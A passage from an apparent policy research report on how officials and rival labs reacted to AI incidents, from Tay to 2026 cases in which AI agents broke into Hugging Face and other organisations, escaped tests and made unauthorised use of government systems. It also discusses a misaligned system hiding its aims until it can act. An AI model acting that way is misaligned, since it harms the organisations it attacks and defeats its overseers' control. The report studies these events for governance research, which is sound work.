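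Each of these pauses came from a developer with an incident of its own, so they are evidence of caution within companies but not of reactions spreading between them. Some were also short. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 44 days after it admitted the attack on Hugging Face. Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, 12 days after it confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies.

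### Calls for a slower pace

In September, staff and executives at the labs began to argue that the whole industry should slow down. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could kill all humans. Evan Hubinger, who leads safety research there, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent system.

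On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, he wanted developers to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and he warned that AI might soon coordinate large numbers of agents across the internet. This scenario resembles what had happened at Hugging Face, so the incident probably influenced his argument, although concern about the speed of AI development is much older.

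Amodei proposed three steps, according to the Indian news agency ANI: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first, the only step it could take alone. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) also reported that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing. Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI in that post.

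Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* mentions several calls from executives and employees for governments to intervene. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" is part of the same campaign.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His example suggests that each developer can judge its own models, which is an argument against holding all developers responsible for one developer's failures.

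Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who wants stricter rules, also objected to the call for coordination. He accused the executives of seeking an exemption from competition law and a part in writing their own regulations. "No to them colluding any further," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. His suspicion is reasonable, since a joint slowdown would also benefit the companies already in the lead. But safety would suffer if competition law kept labs from agreeing on precautions that none of them would take alone.

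### The FTC inquiry started earlier

On 30 September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation began before the public knew about any of the break-ins, so its breadth may not be a reaction to them.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, opened the investigation before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, according to a Reuters report summarised in NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says it opened in the summer. If both are right, the investigation began in the weeks before the disclosure on 21 July. It is unclear what prompted it. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) mentions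 only allegations of unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers.

The incidents seem to have shaped the inquiry once it was under way. In mid-October the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The agency also plans to question senior executives under oath.

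Ferguson had suggested in September that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone. That would cover Google and Meta as well as the two companies that received subpoenas. Engadget reported that the FTC would send demands to other AI companies later, and *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) named METR as a subject of the investigation. METR builds no commercial models, so the inquiry extends beyond developers. The FTC has not said that anyone broke the law, and no penalty is known.

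Engadget also linked the subpoenas to a lawsuit that eight state attorneys general had just filed against OpenAI. That suit concerns young people's safety and mental health on ChatGPT, so it isn't a response to the agents.

### Senator Hawley and the question of liability

Congress concentrated on OpenAI at first. On 9 September Hawley wrote to Altman that "new, disturbing evidence" had led him to open an investigation (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that OpenAI had kept testing after it detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). Senators from both parties sent OpenAI separate questions (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, 2026). As with the letters to xAI in 2025, the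 questions went to the company at fault.

Hawley then broadened his response from one company to all of them. On 30 September he chaired a hearing titled "Rogue AI" and described a bill that would make developers liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and had not built reasonable safeguards. Hawley was responding directly to the Hugging Face incident, and the bill would bind every developer of agents, so it would be a clear example of a response that spread beyond the developer at fault.

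The bill has not become law. RedState, a conservative opinion site that opposes it, reported in *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) that the Democrat Chris Murphy was working with Hawley, but the site expected no progress before the next Congress. It compared the bill to making car manufacturers pay when a robber escapes in one of their cars.

The comparison works for criminals who misuse an AI system, but it works badly for Hugging Face, where no criminal was directing the system. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally entered a computer without authorisation, so when an agent acts on its own there may be nobody to hold responsible. Hawley's bill addresses that gap.

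Several Republicans at the hearing were more concerned about China. Joni Ernst acknowledged people's fears but said the country must keep innovating, and Rick Scott said it had to stay competitive. Krishnan reported that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

### A voluntary accord and a demand to report

President Trump did not want binding limits. In September he called warnings about the dangers of AI a "HOAX" and, according to Axios, said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, he instead hosted technology executives at the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the administration's new term for AI.

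OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord. Fischer and Presta report that the companies committed to four layers of controls and audits. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the commitments as voluntary. Asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, replied at the hearing that a company could choose to stop being morally bound.

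The accord applies to companies with and without incidents, but it is hard to tell how much of it is a response to the agents' break-ins. Executives had spent September warning about far larger dangers, and a voluntary agreement also lets a government answer calls for regulation without regulating.

The next step has a much clearer origin. On 4 October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 9 October Anthropic told the task force about the visa applications and other unauthorised use of government systems. The State Department had not processed any of the applications, and an official said nobody had compromised its systems. The task force responded the same day with a demand to all developers, published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

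The statement names Anthropic's incidents, then says companies across the industry must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, repair the harm and cooperate with law enforcement. It calls this process "not optional". Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the statement a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI firms. No earlier incident has left such direct written evidence that one developer's misconduct led officials to make demands of all the others.

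The demand is much less clearly a rule, since the task force announced no penalties and cited no law. Eight days later, Clayton described mandatory reporting as something the task force was still considering, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). At the end of November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report such break-outs. The task force has 120 days to send Trump its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027.

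State laws are firmer but may not cover these cases. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will set a general deadline of 72 hours. All three states define a critical incident narrowly, and Fischer and Presta conclude that no break-out so far has clearly met the definition. New York's law was final by April 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, so it can't be a response to it.

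### The EU's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act already required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks, document safety tests and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The office had judged the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring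 of how people use the models.

KultureGeek reported that each company received two requests and that the Commission had their replies by 24 November. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing anonymous sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

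The companies have a serious legal defence. The AI Act exempts research and development before a product goes on the market, and the models escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. Bloomberg's sources answer that an escape may show that a company failed to assess the risks of its internal research. The duty to report is also disputed. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property, and the attack on Hugging Face arguably caused none of them. The Commission's guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding.

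Whatever the outcome, the EU is enforcing an existing law against two companies for their own conduct. It has not extended the rule. In September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, went further and called for mandatory testing before release and a legal ban on systems that fail. Their declaration would cover every developer of frontier models, but so far it is only a proposal.

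### Developers with no disclosed incident

A clean measure of spillover includes only developers whose systems did not misbehave. This excludes most of the 2026 reaction, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had agent incidents. xAI and Nvidia had not disclosed any.

| Developer | Agent incident disclosed | Signed the accord | US demand to report | FTC subpoena | EU request for information |
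|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | Yes | None reported | None reported |

xAI and Nvidia took on the same commitments and face the same reporting demand as OpenAI. This is spillover, at least for the demand, because the task force gave Anthropic's conduct as its reason. The burden is light for now. A developer that has had no incidents has nothing to report, and one that broke the accord would face no stated penalty. The two measures that companies can't simply ignore, the subpoenas and the EU's requests, did not reach either of them. They did not reach Google or Meta either, as far as is known, so having an incident did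 not by itself bring legal pressure.

xAI did attract official attention in November, but for another reason. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, had tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help to plan terrorist attacks. All four eventually did, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the test, now plans hearings. The auditors chose the four most popular chatbots and found the same fault in each. That is a common cause, and the fault was help for malicious users, not agents acting on their own.

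The American measures are a poor guide to how officials treat Mistral, the French developer, or the Chinese labs, since none of them signed the accord. The EU's duties could apply to any of them that offers a sufficiently powerful model in Europe, whatever its record. The Chinese labs can't all be treated as developers with clean records in this comparison, because Alibaba's ROME had shown the same sort of unauthorised behaviour seven months before the Hugging Face incident.

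AI companies' customers may have gone further than officials. Several US banks are narrowing their own agents' access and checking how they could stop an agent that oversteps its authority, Hindustan Times reported, citing other reports. These limits could affect a bank's agents whichever company built the model, including agents that had never misbehaved. It is less certain that the break-ins prompted the limits, because regulators and banks were already worried about autonomous systems. On 24 June, almost four weeks before OpenAI's announcement, India's central bank proposed that banks be able to override or shut down their models.

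## What explains why some reactions spread and others did not?

Four of the six incidents led officials to question developers other than the one at fault or impose binding requirements on them. The exceptions were Tay and Grok's praise of Hitler.

The table counts days from when the misconduct became public: 21 February 2024 for Gemini's images, about 25 December 2025 for Grok's images, and 21 July 2026 for the agents, when OpenAI admitted the attack on Hugging Face. The first outside response is the first formal step by an authority or another developer, such as a letter, a court order or a published review. Angry posts don't count because they start within hours.

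| Case | Highest level reached | Evidence for that level | First outside response | General rule | Same fault in other systems at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | 2, the developer's business | Testimony | None documented | None | None known |
| Sydney | 4, scrutiny of other developers | A letter that names Bing among other chatbots | 34 days (Senator Bennet) | None | No similar threats; other faults in two systems that used OpenAI's technology |
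| Gemini's images | 5, a rule for suppliers to the US government | An order that describes the images but doesn't name Google | 9 days (India's advisory, over a text answer) | 518 days | Yes, in Meta's Imagine |
| Grok's posts | 1, perhaps 2 | Documents for level 1, testimony for level 2 | 1 day (Turkish court) | None | None known |
| Grok's images | 5, a rule for providers in the EU | Testimony from legislators and press reports | 11 days (Ofcom) | 214 days, to entry into force | Yes, in nudification apps |
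| The 2026 agents | 4, a demand to all developers with no stated penalty | A statement that names Anthropic's incidents | 9 days (Anthropic's review of its own tests) | None with legal force | Yes, at Anthropic, Meta and Google |

Fast responses did not always spread widely. A Turkish court acted on Grok's posts within a day, but the reaction did not spread beyond Musk's companies. Bennet took about five weeks to respond, but he also wrote to companies whose chatbots he did not fault in his letter.

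### Shared faults and peculiar causes

Responses spread most reliably when other systems had the same fault. The 2026 agents fit this explanation well, because an official who sees four developers with the same problem has little reason to question only one. The Sydney case doesn't fit. Bennet also questioned Google and Meta, though nobody had found another company's chatbot threatening users in that way and his letter described no fault in their chatbots.

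Whether a fault is known to be shared may also depend on whether people look for it in other systems. Reporters tested Meta's Imagine because of Gemini's pictures, and Anthropic searched its old test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. "None known" in the table may therefore mean that few people looked. Tay's fault, for example, was not unique. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), a study of the AI Incident Database's public collection of press reports about AI failures, mentions a chatbot from the Russian company Yandex that gave racist and pro-violence replies.

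A developer can also make its rivals look safe by blaming something specific to its own product. xAI blamed old instructions that no other company used, and no rival announced a review of its own chatbot. Google also blamed something specific, the tuning of a single Gemini image feature, but the eventual rule still covered every company that sells language models to the US government.

This explanation is also weak because developers offer a cause of this kind so often that it can't explain why reactions differ. Microsoft blamed hostile users for Tay, and OpenAI called its agents' attack a by-product of a cybersecurity test. Richards and colleagues found similar excuses in less famous cases. When critics accused Sports Illustrated of publishing articles by invented, AI-generated authors, its publisher said an outside supplier had vouched that humans wrote them. The developer of an algorithm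 that was poor at predicting sepsis pointed out that hospitals could adjust it.

### Illegal conduct and gaps in the law

Grok's sexualised images fit the idea that plainly illegal conduct provokes the widest response, but Gemini's pictures were the first example given in a presidential order even though no authority appears to have called them illegal.

When misbehaviour is illegal, the response may even stay narrow, because officials can use existing law. In *Visible to the Court*, Yu, Hutson and colleagues (2026) studied 559 US federal court opinions in which AI mattered to the dispute and compared them with the AI Incident Database. They concluded that outcomes depended less on where AI had caused harm than on which harms existing statutes recognised. Intellectual property was the most common subject, at 29%, and harmful conduct accounted for 8%. They found no litigation over the safety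 or certification of AI systems. Judges mostly applied old doctrines one dispute at a time, which Yu and colleagues call "piecemeal" governance. A ruling can influence later cases as a precedent, but it directly binds only the parties.

A gap in the law can help a reaction spread. In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of its students had circulated. Nobody knew who had made the tool, and the police could not recover the images. New Jersey committed to drafting a law against such images, and a Democrat and a Republican in Congress reintroduced a federal bill. Richards and colleagues think that the victims' lack of any legal remedy drove this reaction. The case also shows that an incident can lead to proposals for general rules without a famous company at its centre.

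Grok's images met both conditions. Regulators could open cases against X at once because much of the content was illegal, and legislators could still argue that the law did not cover the tools.

### Bills, rivals and factions

The EU was already revising the AI Act when Grok's images spread, so Parliament could add a ban to the revision. The agents' attack on Hugging Face became public more than ten weeks after Parliament and the Council had agreed on that revision, so the Commission could only enforce rules already in the Act.

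A bill in progress helps a reaction spread only if somebody wants to use it. The original AI Act was under negotiation throughout 2023, but nobody is on record as having added a clause because of Sydney. In 2026, several people did want to use a bill in progress. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, initiated the EU ban on sexualised deepfakes, according to a Politico report summarised in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

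Rivals can limit the spread of a response by presenting the developer at fault as an exception. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic presented xAI this way in July 2025, and the reaction did not spread beyond xAI. Musk also tried to set his company apart after the controversy over Gemini's pictures, but the order on "woke AI" covers Grok as well. In 2026 Anthropic searched its own records and reported three break-ins, rather than presenting OpenAI as careless.

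Careful developers have a reason to want better public records. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, predicted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government safety statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. If he is right, a company with a clean record can respond to a rival's scandal by attacking the rival or by helping outsiders tell the two companies apart.

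Adoption by a political party explains the reaction to Gemini's images better than it explains any other case. Republicans took up the issue, and a Republican president signed the order. But because only one party took it up, the rule probably had to wait until that party won the White House. Party adoption doesn't explain the ban that followed Grok's images, which had a committee majority far larger than any one faction could supply. Members of both parties in Congress also criticised Grok's posts, but no rule followed.

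### What a law regulates

How far a reaction spreads depends partly on what the law behind it regulates. An official who opens a case under a law about platforms will produce a response about a platform, even if she has concerns about the rest of the AI industry.

| Law or rule | What it binds | Where officials used it | Effect on other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey's internet law | A post or an account | Grok's posts | None |
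| Digital Services Act | A designated platform or search engine | Grok's posts and images | None from the cases against X |
| US procurement guidance | Every vendor that sells a language model to a federal agency | After Gemini's images | Documents and contract terms for all of them |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Each provider of the most powerful general-purpose models | The 2026 agents | Requests to two companies, both with incidents |
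| AI Act, Article 5 | Any system with a forbidden purpose or without required safeguards | After Grok's images | A duty for every provider |

The AI Act appears twice because its articles work differently. Article 5 prohibits certain practices, so one amendment changed the rules for every image generator on the EU market. Article 55 sets duties that the Commission enforces company by company, so the agents' break-ins led to questions only for OpenAI and Anthropic. On 2 December 2026 the Commission used both approaches, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported. The new ban covered a whole class of systems, while the requests for information under the DSA went only to named services.

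An existing law's unit is set before the incident and limits the response. Legislators writing a new law can choose the unit, so a broad rule may simply reflect an earlier decision to respond broadly. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, described such a decision in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). He thought the Commission lacked the tools and perhaps the determination to act, and concluded that "instead of reprimanding platforms, we should tackle the technology behind it and ban it".

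A ban on a whole class of systems is also harder to enforce. A case against X needs one team at the Commission, but a ban needs regulators in every member state. UA.News reported that Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had not appointed theirs 15 months after the deadline, and that 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments. The ban legally applies to every provider, but some may not face enforcement for some time.

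Whether officials can identify the developer affects what they target. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) contrasts self-driving cars with deepfakes. Uber suspended its road tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, but the industry showed no comparable restraint after releasing generative AI tools that people could use to make deepfakes. The paper attributes the difference to who controls the technology, since identifiable companies run self-driving cars and anonymous users make deepfakes.

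Richards and colleagues found that outsiders react most when neither the developer nor the deployer is known. Such incidents made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with a recorded response, and the responses came from victims, campaigners and legislators.

The two findings are compatible. Officials can deal with a named company alone, and the company can withdraw its own product. If they can't find the company, they have to regulate the type of tool or the people who use it. The Grok image case involved both a named company and many obscure apps, which may be why it led to investigations of X and a general ban.

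### How little six cases can settle

With six cases and six explanations, a good match can easily arise by chance. If an explanation has nothing to do with how far a reaction spread, and each case has an even chance of fitting it, the explanation will still fit at least five of the six cases about 11% of the time (7 in 64). With six such explanations, all independent, there is about an even chance that at least one fits five or more cases.

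The shared-fault explanation is the best of the six explanations and fits five of the six cases. It would fit all six if Bennet's letter did not count as a response to Sydney, and there is a good argument that he would have written it anyway.

The explanations also overlap. Grok's two scandals come closest to a controlled comparison, because they involved the same developer, the same platform and several of the same authorities within six months. But they differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

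Other conditions also changed over the ten years. The DSA and the AI Act did not exist when Tay was online in 2016, and far more people used AI by 2026. The later responses were not independent of the earlier ones either, because Ofcom and the Commission dealt with Grok's images after a year of complaints about X.

Richards and colleagues suggest that it also matters who suffers the harm. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended users, but it opened an investigation within a month of an incident that harmed an organisation. The 2026 agents mostly harmed companies and governments, which would fit this explanation. But Grok's images mostly harmed private individuals, and the legal response went further.

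### What incident databases record

All six cases were famous, and a wide reaction helps make an incident famous. Databases that also list obscure incidents give a better idea of what usually happens. The review *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent and cites Richards and colleagues on patterns of accountability and response.

Richards and colleagues downloaded the AI Incident Database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 press reports. Its editors had marked 163 of the reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. The database defines a response as an official public statement from an organisation allegedly responsible for the system, which should explain what happened, why, and what the organisation will do about it. Richards and colleagues found that only 5 of the 163 met that definition. Two of the official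 statements they describe concerned Tay and Gemini's images, so famous cases are prominent even in this small group.

The other 158 reports contained either a company's remarks to journalists or regulators, or reactions from people who were not responsible for the system. This mistake by the editors allows a rough estimate of how many incidents have a recorded outside reaction. All 23 incidents with more than one marked report included a reaction from an outside party, and some of the 25 with only one may have too. The total is therefore between 23 and 48 of the 962 incidents, or 2.4% to 5.0%.

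That figure makes outside reactions look rarer than they were, because editors began marking responses only in 2023 and were looking for statements from developers. But even if they caught only one in ten of the incidents that drew an outside reaction, the true share would be between 24% and 50%, and at least half of the incidents would still have drawn none. Many of the outside reactions also concerned only the company at fault, so responses that reached other developers must be rarer still.

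Product-level responses seem much more common. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the same database, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They found evidence that someone had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of them, usually after the harm and under outside pressure. But they found no sign of a formal report for 82.9% of the incidents serious enough to call for one under the EU AI Act.

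Mumtaz and colleagues identified these actions through automated analysis based largely on keywords, so an article in which a critic demanded a suspension could count as a suspension. Most of the incidents happened before the AI Act's reporting duties applied, so a missing report isn't evidence that a company broke the law.

For *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues collected 9,705 news articles from three incident databases and used a language model to extract any action taken in response. About 29% of the articles mentioned none. The rest reported so many lawsuits, regulatory orders, market restrictions and outright denials that the researchers had to add new categories to an existing classification of safety measures. But they counted articles rather than incidents, so a scandal with 50 articles counts 50 times as much as one with a single article,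 and the results can't show what share of incidents drew an official response.

The monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a different limitation. It uses language models to find incidents in the news every day, but it links new articles to an incident for only four days, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It is likely to classify later articles as separate events. Of the five cases in the comparison table with an outside response, only Grok's posts drew one within four days, so the monitor would probably not connect the first outside response to the incident in the other four. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to the monitor.

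Nobody has identified the developer in almost half of the reported incidents in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, so it is impossible to tell whether responses to those incidents spread beyond the developer at fault.

Four of the six famous cases led officials to question other developers or impose binding requirements on them, but at most 5% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database have any recorded outside reaction. The database itself favours newsworthy failures. Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told Time that journalists cover only some incidents and that not all of those reach the database. Unreported incidents probably rarely provoke an official response, so the share for all AI failures is probably even lower.

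## How far can this record predict reactions to a misaligned AI system?

None of the six incidents shows how people would treat a misaligned system that hid its aims and then acted on them. Tay, Sydney, Gemini and Grok produced objectionable text and images. The agents of 2026 attacked real organisations, but mostly while working on tests their developers had set. Anyone predicting the reaction to a worse incident has to decide which features of these cases would carry over.

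In the six cases in this record, no authority appears to have made a developer withdraw an AI system because another developer's system had misbehaved. Six cases are too few to show that such withdrawals are rare, even after incidents of the same kind. If each incident had a 39% chance of leading to a forced withdrawal elsewhere, independently of the others, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in six. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore rules out only chances above 39%.

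The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats the matter as unsettled. Its open questions include how the US government and AI companies should respond to a warning shot, and which past warning shots led to effective change.

### Why the reaction might be broader

A misaligned system could do far more harm than a chatbot. Nobody appears to have died in any of the six incidents. More harm would bring a stronger response, but not necessarily a wider one, since a disaster could bankrupt one company and leave its rivals unaffected. For the reaction to spread, people would also have to believe that the rivals' systems could do the same thing.

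Officials might believe that other labs' systems share the fault if they thought the system had acted on purpose. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, said after the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's system in a sense knew its creators had not intended this and did not care, according to *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models says its a wake-up call*, a summary of BBC reporting by the Bulgarian outlet Fakti. If officials accept that view, a developer can't reassure them by blaming a bad instruction, as xAI did in 2025. A developer can delete an instruction in minutes, but a system that disregards its creators' wishes probably learned to do so in training, and other labs train their models in similar ways.

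When a human does harm on purpose, people usually blame that person rather than humans in general. In the experiments on blame, though, participants who read about deliberate sabotage by an AI thought worse of AIs in general, while the same story about a human barely changed their view of humans.

Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety company Apollo Research, took the Hugging Face attack as clear evidence that society does not know how to build powerful agents safely. According to Dagens PS's *AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren*, he said that no human had been involved, nobody had intended the attack and it had done real damage. His conclusion applies to every developer of powerful agents, including those with clean records. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #78*, likewise reported the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic together. Escapes at two labs in one month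 make a shared weakness more likely, although a contractor's configuration error explains much of Anthropic's case.

There is also reason to think that hidden aims would spread suspicion further than any chatbot fault, though this is an inference, not a finding. When Grok praised Hitler, other labs could point to chatbots that didn't. But a misaligned system would have good reason to behave well until it had a chance to act, so good behaviour by another lab's system would be much weaker evidence about its aims. That lab would need some other way to show that its system was safe.

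The fallout from air accidents is easier to contain because investigators can usually find the cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how every plane crash is investigated exhaustively and how engineers worked out exactly what had gone wrong in the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew. The page contrasts this with AI systems, whose unexpected behaviour is much harder to explain. If nobody can find the cause of misconduct by one developer's system, nobody can show that another's is free of it. Officials might then restrict both systems, or restrict neither because they have no clear fault to correct.

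### Why it might stay narrow

The victims of the 2026 attack did not ask for broad restrictions. In September, *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face's CEO Says We Doesn't Need* (Bolt, 2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks existing cyberattack laws are probably enough to govern AI. A month earlier, he had called for companies to publicly report attacks by AI agents. But according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*, he was ambivalent about a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security slow down or shut off a model during a "loss-of-control scenario". His company depends on developers sharing models freely, so he also has a commercial reason to oppose broad rules.

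His co-founder, Thomas Wolf, did describe the attack as a wake-up call for the industry, but he was talking mainly about defence. Hugging Face had faced 17,000 attacks from different internet addresses in a very short time, and he warned other companies to strengthen their security. Someone can therefore see the danger as general and still respond by advising potential victims, without calling for new limits on AI developers.

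A second obstacle is that governments and companies want the technology. Long before the 2026 attacks, Soares himself doubted that governments would respond competently to warning shots (So8res, 2022, *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*). Much of the discussion under his post concerned Covid-19. The pandemic had not stopped governments from funding gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, even though many people considered it a plausible source of a future pandemic.

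Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that Covid was only one example and that governments can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. But he put the chance of a sane government response at only about 10%. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, recalled research by the philosopher Anders Sandberg that found things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons had little value in modern warfare, and industry could replace CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, with equally good alternatives. A third commenter concluded that AI would be hard to ban, because it is very profitable and far more useful than many of the military technologies that governments have failed to ban.

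Nuclear weapons are a partial counterexample, because few of the many states with reason to want them have built them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep them from spreading, and had enough power over smaller states to insist. A commenter called Mau thought a salient AI warning shot would give the United States and China a similar incentive.

A US restriction in 2026 suggests how demand for AI can limit a government's response. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models Mythos 5 and Fable 5, citing national security. It lifted the restrictions a few weeks later, according to Fakti. The government was responding to what the models could do rather than to misconduct, so the case bears on the related question of whether a government that considers one lab's models dangerous will treat other labs' models the same way. In this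 case it restricted only Anthropic's.

Competitors also find it hard to stop together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to players in the prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A lab that paused alone would lose ground to the others. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast after the Hugging Face attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", and his employee Leo Gao compared the coming surge in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction that the labs could survive only by coordinating. But Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, which it could do without anyone else's agreement.

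National rivalry makes the same problem harder. A commenter under So8res's post argued that the US government would accept a great deal of risk to stay ahead of China. On 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI admitted the attack, a White House adviser accused the Chinese company Moonshot of a "large-scale" effort to steal the capabilities of leading American systems. An administration worried about Moonshot has a strong reason not to restrain American labs that have done nothing wrong.

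### What forecasters expected

The most direct forecast comes from a two-day workshop in 2023, where Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute brought together about 20 forecasters and experts. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports that they saw a 30% chance that the US would, by 2025, limit the computing power used to train AI if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first, and a 10% chance otherwise. Such limits would have applied to every developer, not only the one at fault.

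The ratio used for correlated responses is smaller than the threefold difference, because it divides by the ordinary probability, which includes the years with a catastrophe. If the catastrophe had a 25% chance of happening (an invented figure), the ordinary probability of limits would be 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 10% = 15%, and the ratio would be 30% / 15% = 2.

The workshop also set a low bar for a catastrophe, defining it as a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that led a senior official in one of five major powers to express concern publicly. Britain is one of the five, so Keir Starmer's condemnation of Grok's images would count as the required expression of concern. The participants put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 80%. A minister's statement seems unlikely to triple the odds of limits on the whole industry. On average, only five or six people answered each question.

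The workshop also underestimated what governments would do without a disaster. It gave a 15% chance that the United States would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, five months after the forecasts came out. His successor revoked the order in January 2025.

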